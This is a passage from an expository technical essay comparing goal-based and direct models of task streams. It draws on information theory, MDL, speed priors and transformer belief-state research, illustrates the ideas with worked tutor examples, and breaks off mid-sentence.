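A minimal goal model treats goals that lead to the same future tasks as one goal. With two such goals, a learner that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 makes the same forecasts as a learner that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Accurate forecasts therefore can't show which of the two goals the designer has.

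A trained network may still keep unnecessary distinctions because, as Ortega and colleagues note, the meta-learning objective doesn't enforce minimality. Networks often end up with more memory states than they need, and training from different random starting points can produce different sets of states.

### A test for when the goal is redundant

A direct model works from some surface summary of the past, such as counts and recent marks. Call this summary Z, the next task T and the goal G, and let H(T | Z) be the average number of bits needed to encode the next task using the best forecast from Z. The *mutual information* between the goal and the next task, given the summary, is

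I(G; T | Z) = H(T | Z) − H(T | Z, G).

It is the average number of bits that someone who already had Z would save by being told the goal. If it is zero, the goal is redundant for that task.

When Z includes the situation and the condition at the start of the section holds, the same number limits what the rest of the past can add. The past can improve on Z only by being evidence about the goal, and evidence about the goal can't be worth more than the goal itself:

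H(T | Z) − H(T | past) ≤ I(G; T | Z).

When the goal is redundant, a direct model using the summary Z is already as good as any predictor that sees only the past. For example, suppose every tutor in a population sets whichever kind of exercise the pupil is worst at, whatever the tutor's aim. Once Z includes the pupil's average mark for each kind, knowing the tutor's aim doesn't improve predictions of the next exercise.

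A goal that makes no difference to the next exercise may matter ten exercises later, so showing that a goal is redundant for the whole stream requires applying the test to all later tasks together. The test also needs data with recorded goals, so in practice it is easiest to run on simulated designers.

Even if the result is positive, a learner may not save that many bits, because it has to infer the goal. A goal model can use only information from the past or the prior. Some direct model can always match its forecasts, so the goal model can gain an advantage only by learning faster or by taking fewer bits to describe. It would learn faster because its prior rules out most patterns before any data arrive.

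### Two tutors who start out the same

Suppose half of all tutors want their learners to become fluent in addition, and the other half want to prepare them for subtraction. Both kinds set the same two-digit additions until the learner gets five right in a row. After that, the first kind sets only three-digit additions and the second kind only subtractions. The learner knows all this and can see the marks, but doesn't know which kind of tutor it has.

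Every exercise before the threshold takes 0 bits, because both goals predict it with certainty. The first exercise after the threshold takes 1 bit, because the learner gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. That exercise reveals the goal, so every later one takes 0 bits. Knowing the goal in advance would therefore save exactly 1 bit over the whole course. Even a learner that inferred goals perfectly from the exercises couldn't save that bit, because the exercises before the threshold contain no evidence about the goal.

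Now suppose the tutor's wording in the first lesson is a clue. Some tutors say "let's get quick at these" and others say "before we move on", and in 90% of courses the phrase matches the tutor's goal. After hearing it, the learner gives the indicated goal a probability of 0.9. At the threshold this is right nine times in ten, when the exercise takes −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and wrong one time in ten, when it takes −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits. The average is

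0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the clue saves 0.53 bits. (If the learner also has to predict the phrase, that takes 1 bit with or without a goal model, because the two phrases are equally common.) The saving depends on treating the clue as no more reliable than it is. A learner that gave the indicated goal a probability of 0.999 would average 1.00 bits, no better than one that ignored the wording.

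In the second lesson, the learner has to remember which phrase was used, because the two phrases belong to different causal states. They give the same forecast for the next exercise but different forecasts for the exercise after the threshold. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a predictor concerned only with the near future could merge such pasts and use less memory. A learner that did this would lose the 0.53 bits later. After the first subtraction, the wording no longer affects any forecast, so the learner can forget it.

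A direct model with data from many courses can do all of this without a variable for the tutor's goal, by counting how often each phrase came before subtraction. Suppose it has data from 100 courses, 50 with each phrase, and the tutor moved on to subtraction in 45 of the 50 that began with "before we move on". Using the earlier counting rule (add one to the count and two to the total), it estimates the probability of subtraction after that phrase as 46/52, or 0.885. Its expected loss at the next threshold is then 0.471 bits, compared with 0.469 for a learner given the true reliability. Learning the two rates adds about 6.5 bits of loss over the 100 courses.

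The two methods differ when a tutor says something new, such as "you'll need this for take-aways". The direct model has no counts for that phrase, so it is back to 1 bit. A goal model with prior knowledge of the language can infer which goal the phrase suggests on first use. The extra information comes from the prior, which must already include what take-aways are and why a tutor would mention them.

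### Order-independent streams and de Finetti's theorem

A hidden variable can summarize a stream well without being anyone's goal. The clearest case is a stream whose order doesn't affect its probability. Under the counting rule, the sequence carrying, carrying, no carrying, carrying has a probability of 1/20. If the exercise without carrying comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Streams in which every reordering is equally likely are called *exchangeable*.

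In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every endless exchangeable stream of yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of coin tosses. It behaves exactly as if someone had drawn a hidden rate θ at random and then chosen each outcome independently with that probability. A sequence of n exercises, k of which need carrying, has the probability

∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ w(θ) dθ,

where w is the prior over rates. Only k and n appear in the formula, so the two counts are a sufficient statistic. This is why the coin-predicting network that Ortega and colleagues trained had memory states that formed a lattice of counts.

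Sometimes the hidden rate corresponds to a goal. Tutors who want their pupils to master carrying might include it at random in 80% of exercises, while tutors who want general practice include it in 50%. Inferring the rate is then the same as inferring the goal. After 100 exercises, 80 of them with carrying, the odds in favour of the first kind of tutor are more than 200 million to one, so knowing the goal would add almost nothing to predictions made from the counts.

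But de Finetti's theorem guarantees a rate even when nothing in the task generator corresponds to one. Suppose a worksheet program works like an urn. It starts with one card marked "carrying" and one marked "plain", draws a card at random, sets that kind of exercise, and puts the card back along with another of the same kind. Its probabilities are exactly those of the counting rule, so its stream is exchangeable, and the theorem describes it as having a hidden rate θ, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. The program itself contains no such rate. If early draws happen to favour one kind of exercise, that kind becomes more common later. A learner that infers θ will predict the next exercises as well as anyone can from the past ones, but it would be wrong to conclude from an inferred rate of 80% that the program was designed to make pupils carry 80% of the time.

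The theorem requires an endless sequence of tasks. If a tutor shuffles ten carrying and ten plain exercises and hands them out, every order is equally likely, but a carrying exercise first lowers the probability that the next one needs carrying from 0.5 to 0.47. No mixture of rates can do this, because under a mixture each carrying exercise is evidence for a higher rate. The theorem also doesn't cover adaptive curricula, because a tutor who moves on after five right answers in a row is reacting to the order of events, which counts don't record.

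### Transformers that track hidden states

To test whether networks keep a posterior over hidden variables, researchers have used settings where they can calculate the correct one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from *hidden Markov models*, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An ideal predictor keeps a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule.

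Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal inside it. The researchers recorded the network's residual stream, the vector of 64 activations that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to map it to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the mapped points and became sharper as training went on. It was still there when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

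The second process is closer to the two tutors. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. An observer who starts in the middle has to work out where each group of three begins. This gives 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next bit and differ only in their forecasts for later bits. Shai and colleagues found that a network trained only to predict the next symbol still kept these states apart. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol forecasts poorly (0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. This fits the theory, because the final layer only has to forecast the next symbol, while the network as a whole must preserve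 anything that will matter later.

This experiment showed that the information was present, but not that the network used it to make predictions. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Later work has extended the explanation and the scale.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a transformer computes beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier positions, handles all positions in parallel. In a one-layer network trained on Mess3, attention added up separate corrections from each earlier symbol, with weights that fell off exponentially with distance. This produced a different fractal from the correct one, and the layer after attention reshaped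 it into nearly the right form. The network had learned an approximation to Bayesian updating that suited its architecture.

A task stream usually has more than one hidden variable, such as the tutor's goal and the pupil's skill. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on symbols that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, compared with 242 for tracking every combination of their states, and the trained network used about 11. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, which correlates the evidence about the five processes and makes separate tracking less accurate. Networks still used about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, if the noise was strong enough. A learner might therefore at first infer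 goal and skill separately, even when the evidence links them. For example, a tutor might set an easy exercise because the pupil is struggling or because the tutor wants to build confidence.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict the combined sequence from two hidden processes that respond to each other's output, as a tutor and a pupil do. They could read the transformer's beliefs about each process separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced its belief about one process with a belief from a different history. In their main example, this moved the transformer's forecast about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, so the transformer was using these beliefs. The method did not work for every process they tried.

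In one set of experiments, hiding one system's outputs made the problem harder. An ideal predictor needed 8 dimensions when it saw both systems' outputs but about 22 when it saw only one system's, because its beliefs about the two systems no longer separated. Trained networks also used more dimensions when one system's outputs were hidden. This suggests that a learner may have a harder job if it sees a tutor's exercises but not the pupil's answers, and that its beliefs about the tutor's goal will be harder to isolate.

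All these networks were trained on the processes they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six existing open-weight language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear map from the activations recovered the correct beliefs, with a best-layer R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting a belief shifted the predictions accordingly, while inserting a random belief did not.

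Some of that accuracy comes from the method. For most of the processes, the maps also scored surprisingly well on strings that had only short-range patterns, though usually not as well as on the real ones. Balcells and colleagues also selected processes that the models could predict well. They leave open whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions. A learner needs that part to remember a tutor's phrase from the first lesson until it becomes useful.

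### From hidden states to hidden goals

The experiments make it plausible that a network trained on many tutors would keep a posterior over a variable that distinguishes them, even during lessons in which all tutors set the same exercises. Shai and colleagues (2024) suggest that language models face a similar problem with the people in their training data, since a model has to infer both what kind of user it is dealing with and what state that user is in. A designer's fixed goal is the same sort of hidden variable, though their experiments did not include such a designer.

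They don't imply that the network would represent the goal as a goal. With two kinds of tutor, the posterior is a single number, so its possible values form a line segment. The segment is the same whether its ends stand for "wants fluency in addition" and "wants to get to subtraction" or for worksheet programs 1 and 2. Researchers can find the segment with a linear map only because they already know the correct posterior for every sequence of past tasks, and they choose the labels for its ends.

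The stream of tasks also can't show whether its generator has goals. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given process, so a generator with goals and one without can produce identical tasks. Ehrlich and colleagues prove the stronger result that any joint process of two sequences, such as exercises and answers, can be written as two agents responding to each other. Their "agents" are probabilistic machines with inputs, outputs and memory, and the definition doesn't require them to have goals. Finding a separate variable for the tutor in a network would therefore be weak evidence that the network models a purpose.

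Overwriting beliefs could provide better evidence if researchers also changed the tutor's circumstances. They could write the "wants to get to subtraction" belief into a network, then add a message from the school telling the tutor that subtraction has moved to next year. If the belief works as a goal, the network should stop predicting subtraction after the threshold, even if no tutor in its training data received such a message. If it works only as a label for tutors who set subtraction, the network should keep predicting subtraction until the exercises change.

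## The break-even point between a goal model and a direct model

Whether a goal model takes fewer bits than a direct model depends partly on the length of the stream. Learning a direct model's parameters from the tasks adds fewer bits per task as the stream goes on. A goal model takes bits up front for its planner, then a small additional amount for each task if the designer doesn't act quite as the planner predicts.

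For a stream of n tasks, the code length under a direct model with k free parameters is roughly

(k/2) · log₂ n + n · D,

where D is the average loss per task of a predictor that has the right parameter values from the start. The code length under a goal model is at most

P + log₂(number of goals) + n · (D + m).

P is the length of the planner in bits. The second term is the most it can take to find out which goal the designer has, if all the goals start out equally likely. The last term contains the *misfit* m, the extra bits per task that the goal model needs because the designer does not act exactly as the planner says. (If the planner uses facts that the direct model doesn't record, m can be negative, and the goal model then has an advantage that has nothing to do with learning speed.)

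### A tutor with 64 contexts

Suppose a tutor sets exercises in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The direct model is a table with one row per context. A context consists of six yes-or-no facts: whether the pupil got the latest exercise of each kind right, whether a test is due within a week, and whether the pupil has done the homework. That makes 64 contexts. Each row holds a probability for each kind of exercise. These four probabilities add up to one, so each row has three free parameters and the table has 192.

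The model learns each row only from the tasks in that row's context. If all contexts are equally common, each row gets n/64 tasks, so learning the table takes 96 · log₂(n/64) bits. If some contexts are rarer than others, the formula gives a somewhat smaller total.

The goal model has sixteen goals, one for each set of kinds that the tutor might want the pupil to master, from none of them to all four. Finding the right goal takes at most 4 bits. Let the planner be 300 bits long and the misfit 0.05 bits per task. Both totals contain n · D, which cancels, so before paying for the planner the goal model saves about

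96 · log₂(n/64) − 0.05n − 4 bits.

The table shows how many bits each model needs beyond n · D.

| Tasks | Direct model (learning the table) | Goal model (planner, goal and misfit) | Goal model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 192 | 317 | −125 |
| 755 | 342 | 342 | 0 |
| 2,770 | 522 | 443 | 79 |
| 6,870 | 648 | 648 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 796 | 1,304 | −508 |

In streams shorter than about 750 tasks, the direct model is better. It predicts badly at first, but the bits it loses to early mistakes total less than the length of the planner. Between roughly 750 and 6,900 tasks, the goal model is better, because the direct model's table is still learning 64 separate rows that the planner can derive from one goal. In longer streams, the direct model is better again, because its table has learned what this tutor does, including the habits the planner gets wrong, while the goal model still loses 0.05 bits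 on every task. Researchers have measured a similar trade-off between loss and complexity in transformers.

The saving peaks at about 380 bits, near 2,800 tasks. At that point, one more task adds as many bits to the misfit as it adds to learning the table. For any k and m, the peak comes at about 0.72 · k/m tasks.

### Changing the planner and the misfit

A longer planner reduces the goal model's lead by the same number of bits at every stream length. The misfit matters more as the stream gets longer, so it mostly determines when the goal model falls behind again.

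| Planner (bits) | Misfit (bits per task) | Goal model leads | Largest lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | from 310 to 9,900 tasks | 179 |
| 300 | 0.05 | from 750 to 6,900 tasks | 79 |
| 350 | 0.05 | from 1,340 to 5,000 tasks | 29 |
| 400 | 0.05 | never | none |
| 300 | 0.1 | never | none |
| 300 | 0.025 | from 650 to 19,500 tasks | 175 |
| 300 | 0 | from 575 tasks on | keeps growing |

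Halving the misfit doubles the stream length at which the saving peaks and adds 96 bits to the peak. With a 300-bit planner, the goal model never leads if the misfit is above about 0.09. With zero misfit, it stays ahead once it leads, and its lead grows by 96 bits each time the stream doubles in length, because the table's predictions keep approaching the planner's but never quite match them.

A 300-bit planner is very short: 37 characters of ordinary computer text, about the length of "set the kind with the lowest marks". Longer planners become worthwhile when one goal has consequences in more situations. With 1,024 contexts instead of 64 and the same misfit, the saving peaks at about 6,100 bits, after about 44,000 tasks.

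### Misfit that can be repaired

Suppose that in each context the tutor sets one kind of exercise 94% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time, which makes D about 0.42 bits. If the planner correctly identifies the most common kind but gives it a probability of 0.86, the misfit is about 0.05 bits. A learner can remove this misfit by estimating a single lapse rate from the data, as the agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues did. Estimating the rate takes about 6 bits in total over 2,770 tasks.

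If the planner has the tutor's lapse rate right but the wrong favourite in one of the 64 contexts, each task in that context takes an extra 5.1 bits. Over the whole stream, the misfit averages 0.08 bits per task, enough to remove most of the goal model's lead. The error is easy to repair by treating that context as an exception. Specifying the context takes 6 bits, and learning its row takes about 8 more by the time the stream has 2,770 tasks. Without the exception, the goal model would have lost 220 bits on that context by then.

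A table therefore eventually becomes better than a goal model only if the goal model's misfit has no short description. For example, a tutor might have a slightly different habit in each context, perhaps because different worksheets are to hand. Listing the exceptions would then take almost as many bits as learning the table.

### When each context has few tasks

At the first break-even point, each row has only about 12 tasks, too few for the term (k/2) · log₂ n to be reliable. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (2016) compared this term with an exact measure of a model's complexity for variables with 10 and 100 categories. It found the approximation very bad, and worse with more categories. A version that includes the constant this term omits became very good once there were about 100 observations per category. For the tutor, that would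 mean 400 tasks in each context, or 25,600 in all, and the goal model loses its lead long before then.

With four kinds of exercise, we can calculate the bits directly. Let each row use the counting rule that adds one to the count of each kind and four to the total. After 12 tasks, the formula gives 5.4 bits for learning a row. The true average depends on how predictable the tutor is:

- If all four kinds are equally likely, it is 1.4 bits.
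- If the tutor sets one kind 94% of the time and the others 2% each, it is 6.2 bits.
- If the tutor always sets the same kind in that context, it is 8.8 bits.

The first figure is low because the counting rule initially gives all four kinds the same probability, which is correct in that case. Over 64 contexts, the three cases total 90, 399 and 565 bits, while the formula gives 344. For the random tutor and the perfectly regular one, the formula is off by more than 200 bits, far more than the goal model's lead of 79 bits.

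For the tutor with a 94% favourite, the direct calculation puts the goal model ahead from about 450 tasks to about 7,100. The formula therefore places the start of the lead too late but its end about right. For a tutor who chooses almost at random, a 300-bit planner would never save enough bits to offset its length. The three regimes are more reliable than the exact break-even points, and they are most likely to appear when the designer behaves consistently within each context.

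Learning can also take more bits than the formula gives if the direct model has the wrong form. *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates* (Grünwald and Kotłowski, 2010) studies codes that predict each item with the current best estimate of a single parameter. When no value of the parameter matches the data source, the usual half of log₂ n bits grows in proportion to the variance of the data. For example, if a model assumes that the number of exercises per lesson follows a Poisson distribution, but the real variance is three times what the model assumes, learning the parameter takes about three times as many bits. Bayesian mixtures and two-part codes avoid this problem, and so does a simple yes-or-no count.

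### A learner that already models people

"Set the kind with the lowest marks" is a planner only for a learner that knows English, what marks are, and why a tutor would care about low ones. The length of a planner therefore depends on what the learner already knows. The *conditional description length* of a planner is the number of bits needed to describe it to a learner with a given background. Algorithmic information theory has a similar measure. Following Andrei Kolmogorov, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) defines the conditional complexity of x given y as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) uses a version for learners with limited computing time, which measures the length of the best program for one body of data when another is available. Here the first would be the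 task stream, and the second could be a large collection of human writing.

A language model trained on such writing has already learned much about how people teach, test and plan. If it has learned a thousand patterns of human behaviour, identifying the one that fits a tutor takes about 10 bits, so P is close to zero. The goal model then leads almost from the start. In a new context, the table gives each of the four kinds a probability of 1/4 and loses 2 bits on the first task, while the goal model loses about 0.47 bits. At that rate, by the third task the goal model has made up the 4 bits it needed to identify the goal. It stays ahead until about 15,000 tasks, when the loss from misfit has cancelled the whole saving.

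A learner trained only on synthetic puzzles would have to learn the planner from the stream itself. It may have learned a general search routine from the puzzles, which would help, but it would still lack any description of pupils, marks and tests. If that description took 3,000 bits, the goal model would never beat the table on the 64-context stream, where it can save at most 380 bits. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that a system trained in a generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text.

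The difference is smaller if the learner meets many tutors. Suppose there are sixteen types of tutor, one for each goal. A direct model can give each type a label and its own table of 64 rows, or 1,024 rows in all, while the goal model uses one planner for all of them. Both need up to 4 bits to identify each new tutor's type. By the formula, a planner of 3,000 bits would be worthwhile between roughly 4,400 and 165,000 tasks. If every tutor sets 640 exercises, that is from the seventh tutor to about the 258th. So without human text, a goal model needs more tasks to become the shorter description, but it may still do so if enough purposeful people set the tasks.

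### If the direct model can be any program

A table is a weak direct model, and a better one could match the goal model's forecasts exactly. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, regardless of how that program works. Goal models and direct models hardly differ by this measure.

The reason is the *invariance theorem*, which extends Orseau and colleagues' point about interpreters from devices and agents to any two programming languages. However long a stream is, the lengths of its shortest descriptions in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of an interpreter. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this also holds for conditional complexity, so giving both languages the same background knowledge doesn't remove the constant.

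If both classes can use all programs, therefore, neither can gain an ever-growing advantage over the other. In the worked example, the direct model overtakes the goal model because the goal model is not allowed to correct its fixed planner. When the misfit is zero, the goal model's lead keeps growing only because the table has to relearn 192 numbers that a more capable direct model could compute.

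The constant matters less as the stream gets longer. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that it can be arbitrarily large and greatly affects short ones. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable choices of language to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*. That margin is too wide for the tutor, because a different choice of language could reverse a lead of 79 bits.

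A real learner's architecture and earlier training have already fixed its language. For such a learner, the constant is mostly the length of the planner, which is the number we wanted to know and which theorems about very long streams can't determine.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. A planner may be short to describe and slow to use, for example if it compares every possible course of lessons before choosing the next exercise, whereas a table only has to look up a row. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied priors that take this into account. In the version they introduced, the cost of a program is

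length in bits + log₂(running time),

so each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A program that takes a million times as long as another of the same length costs 20 bits more.

If the planner searches every sequence of the next h exercises, it must check 4ʰ sequences for four kinds of exercise, which adds about 2h bits. Looking ten exercises ahead would reduce the goal model's largest lead from 79 bits to 59, and looking forty ahead would eliminate it. An efficient planner that finds the weakest kind directly would add hardly more bits than the table.

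Under this prior, if one program produces a sequence quickly, the combined weight of all programs that become ever slower relative to it shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. A quick rule that sets the same exercises as a slow planner would therefore eventually outweigh the planner, even if the rule were longer. But the prior doesn't rule out goal models in general. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on it learns any source whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. A tutor who plans efficiently is such a source. With loss measured between 0 and 1 per prediction, the predictor's total extra loss over n predictions is at most on the order of √(n log n), so the extra loss per prediction goes to zero.

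Running time also weakens the invariance argument, as Orseau and colleagues observed. A direct model that contains an interpreter for goal programs has to run the planner too, so its penalty includes the planning time as well as the interpreter's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* uses a fixed time limit instead of a penalty that grows with running time, and selects the program with the shortest total description among those that finish in time. A planner that exceeds the limit is therefore excluded. The learner could still store the planner's answers for common situations, but it would then be using a table instead of planning.

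### Using both models

A learner can avoid choosing between the two models by giving each a prior weight of 1/2 and predicting with the Bayesian mixture. For any stream of tasks, the mixture needs at most one bit more than the better model to encode the whole stream, whether or not either model is correct.

However, the mixture can be slow to favour a model that starts predicting better partway through, a weakness that van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two models, one using only the previous character and the other using the previous two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of some 40,000 bits. After that the more complex model predicted better, but the mixture kept giving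 more weight to the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the other model's total caught up. Switching models at about character 100,000 would have saved some 40,000 bits compared with the mixture.

The same would happen to a learner that already models people and meets the tutor with 64 contexts. By task 2,770 the goal model is about 380 bits ahead, so the mixture gives it odds of 2³⁸⁰ to one. From then on the table makes better predictions, but the mixture keeps using the goal model for another 12,000 tasks.

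Van Erven and colleagues solve this with the *switch distribution*, a mixture over sequences of models instead of single models, such as "use the goal model up to task 2,770, then the table". The table counts from the first task, so it already has data from the earlier tasks when the switch happens. In the two-model version that Grünwald and Roos describe, a switch at task i has a prior weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the penalty for switching at task 2,770 is 23 bits. By task 15,000, the switching learner is more than 350 bits ahead of both single models. If half the prior weight is on never switching, the switch distribution needs at most one bit more than the ordinary mixture, even when switching doesn't help.

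Switching also changes the result for a learner that needs 300 bits to describe the planner. Without switching, it loses its advantage after 6,900 tasks. If it switches to the direct model when its lead peaks at 79 bits, the switch uses 23 of those bits, and it stays 56 bits ahead of a learner that used the direct model throughout, however long the stream becomes. Including a planner can therefore save bits overall even in a very long stream where the learner uses it only at the beginning.

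Li, Bornschein and Hutter found the catch-up problem in neural networks too (*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, 2023). They used several models of different sizes to predict labels from the features that image networks had learned, and the best model changed as the amount of data grew. An ordinary Bayesian mixture gave significantly longer codes than methods that allowed switching between models. In their main method, the probability of a switch falls as the data accumulate. By their bound, a single switch between two models in a stream of 15,000 tasks would add about 16 bits to the code.

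Another way to combine the models is to start each row of the table with the planner's forecast and revise it as counts accumulate. The learner then predicts well in contexts it has never seen and corrects the planner in those it has seen often. The goal affects its forecasts less and less as a context becomes familiar, so there is no single moment when the learner drops the goal model.

All these methods combine forecasts, which is safer than picking one model. Grünwald and Roos report that when every candidate is wrong, both minimum description length and Bayesian methods can select a model that predicts much worse than another candidate, even with fairly large samples. Real tutors are unlikely to match either a simple planner or a table of 64 contexts exactly. They also change what they do, for example when the school drops division from the test, and many rows of the table may then need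 new data at once. With the general form of the switch distribution, a learner can return to the goal model at that point and go back to the table once the table's predictions have caught up.

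## Six task streams, and what the goal adds in each

How much a goal model saves depends heavily on the kind of task stream. The six streams below range from a program that draws exercises at random to a tutor who hides what the lessons are for. Each case compares the goal model with the best surface summary a learner could reasonably keep, because almost any goal model looks good next to a poor summary.

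### Independent draws from a fixed program

Suppose a worksheet program picks each exercise independently, choosing multiplication 70% of the time and addition, subtraction and division 10% of the time each. The counts of the four kinds are then a sufficient statistic. A learner that starts with the right percentages needs 1.36 bits per exercise on average. A learner that starts without them and uses the add-one counting rule needs about 11 bits more in total over the first 1,000 exercises, and another 5 over the next 9,000.

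Knowing anyone's goal could save at most those few bits, by giving the learner a better starting forecast. A 300-bit planner would always add more bits than it saved here, so the direct model is shorter.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a common example of such a stream in robotics, called *domain randomisation*. Developers train a robot in a simulator whose settings, such as the positions of obstacles, change at random from one episode to the next, regardless of how well the robot is doing. The developers had reasons for choosing the range of settings, but once the robot has experienced that range, knowing those reasons doesn't help it predict the next episode any better.

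### One purpose in many formats

Suppose a tutor wants a pupil to understand carrying, and sets two exercises in each of 32 formats, including column sums, clock times (sixty minutes make an hour) and weights (sixteen ounces make a pound). The obvious surface summary is a table with one row per format. If an exercise might train any of eight skills, predicting the skill with the add-one rule takes 3 bits for the first exercise in a format and 2.2 for the second, or 165 bits over all 32 formats. A learner that knows the tutor wants to teach a single skill needs 3 bits to identify it, and almost none after that.

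Some general rules are less specific than the tutor's goal. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) studies how a learner could acquire *overhypotheses*, abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses it considers. The main example, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, is a stack of bags of marbles. You empty several bags and find that each is all black or all white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you expect the rest of that bag to be black too. The paper's model learns both the mix of colours in each bag and how uniform bags are in general. After 20 uniform bags and a single black marble from a new one, it predicted that the new bag would be 99% black, compared with 75% for a version that couldn't learn about bags in general.

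For the tutor, the matching overhypothesis is that each format trains one skill. A learner with this rule needs 3 bits for the first exercise in each new format and almost none for the second, or 96 bits in all. That is better than the table but much worse than knowing the goal, because the learner can't use the rule to predict which skill a new format will train.

How fast a learner can pick up a general rule depends on how its data are spread. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles in various arrangements. Its confidence that bags are uniform was highest when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it made confident predictions about those bags but uncertain ones about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity.

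*Learning a Theory of Causality* (Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum, 2010) reports a similar pattern at a more abstract level. A simulated ideal learner had to discover how causal relations work in general while also working out which variables affect which in 50 small systems. It usually found the correct general theory before it had worked out most of the systems, an effect the paper calls the "blessing of abstraction". After about 60 observations per system, it did as well on the individual systems as a learner given the correct theory from the start. Variety helped a great deal. Learning was very slow with only five systems, but with 500 the learner caught up with the other conditions after three observations of each. Similarly, a learner could become confident that the tutor cares about carrying while still knowing little about any one format.

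However, the ideal learner learned the general theory extremely slowly when no observable feature marked the variables that someone had manipulated from outside. Features that marked half of those variables were enough to avoid this. The learner also had the advantage of choosing from a list of only 691 possible theories, which a neural network doesn't have.

There is some evidence that young children learn this way too. In an experiment that Kemp and colleagues modelled, 17-month-olds played for eight weeks with two objects from each of four invented categories. Objects in the same category shared only their shape. When the children were then tested on a new category, they picked the object with the matching shape 70% of the time, which children of that age don't normally do. Children who had the same training without hearing the categories named did not extend the shape rule to new categories,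 and the model doesn't explain why.

An overhypothesis doesn't have to be about anyone's purpose, since nobody needs to have arranged the marbles. If the learner can already recognise carrying in every format, a direct model can pool its counts across formats and needs only about 30 bits for the 64 exercises. The goal model's advantage is then 27 bits minus the length of its planner. The goal helps more when the learner hasn't already identified a feature that the formats share. The easiest way to find what connects clock times with ounces may then be to consider what a tutor would use both for.

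### Examples chosen to teach

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* uses the number game to study how people generalise. In the game, a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. A player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people conclude that it accepts powers of two, although "even numbers" fits the examples just as well.

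The explanation is the size of the two sets. If each example is a random draw from the accepted numbers, a set with s members gives it a probability of 1/s. A teaching page by the Gureckis Lab counts six powers of two and fifty even numbers. The four examples therefore favour powers of two by a factor of

(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800, or about 12 bits,

with each example contributing about 3 bits. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. His model averages the predictions of 5,083 candidate sets, and it matched the judgments of eight people well (an R² of 0.91). Without the size principle the match was worse (0.74), because the model could no longer explain why people become so sure of a rule after four examples when they are vague after one.

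These 12 bits depend on the examples coming from the set, not on anyone's intention, since a random number generator restricted to the accepted numbers would also provide them. If someone instead picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random and reported whether the program accepts each one, the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 would be equally probable under both hypotheses and so give no evidence either way. Psychologists call random draws from the set *strong sampling*, and random draws from everything, with labels added afterwards, *weak sampling*.

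A teacher doesn't draw at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher who prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right answer:

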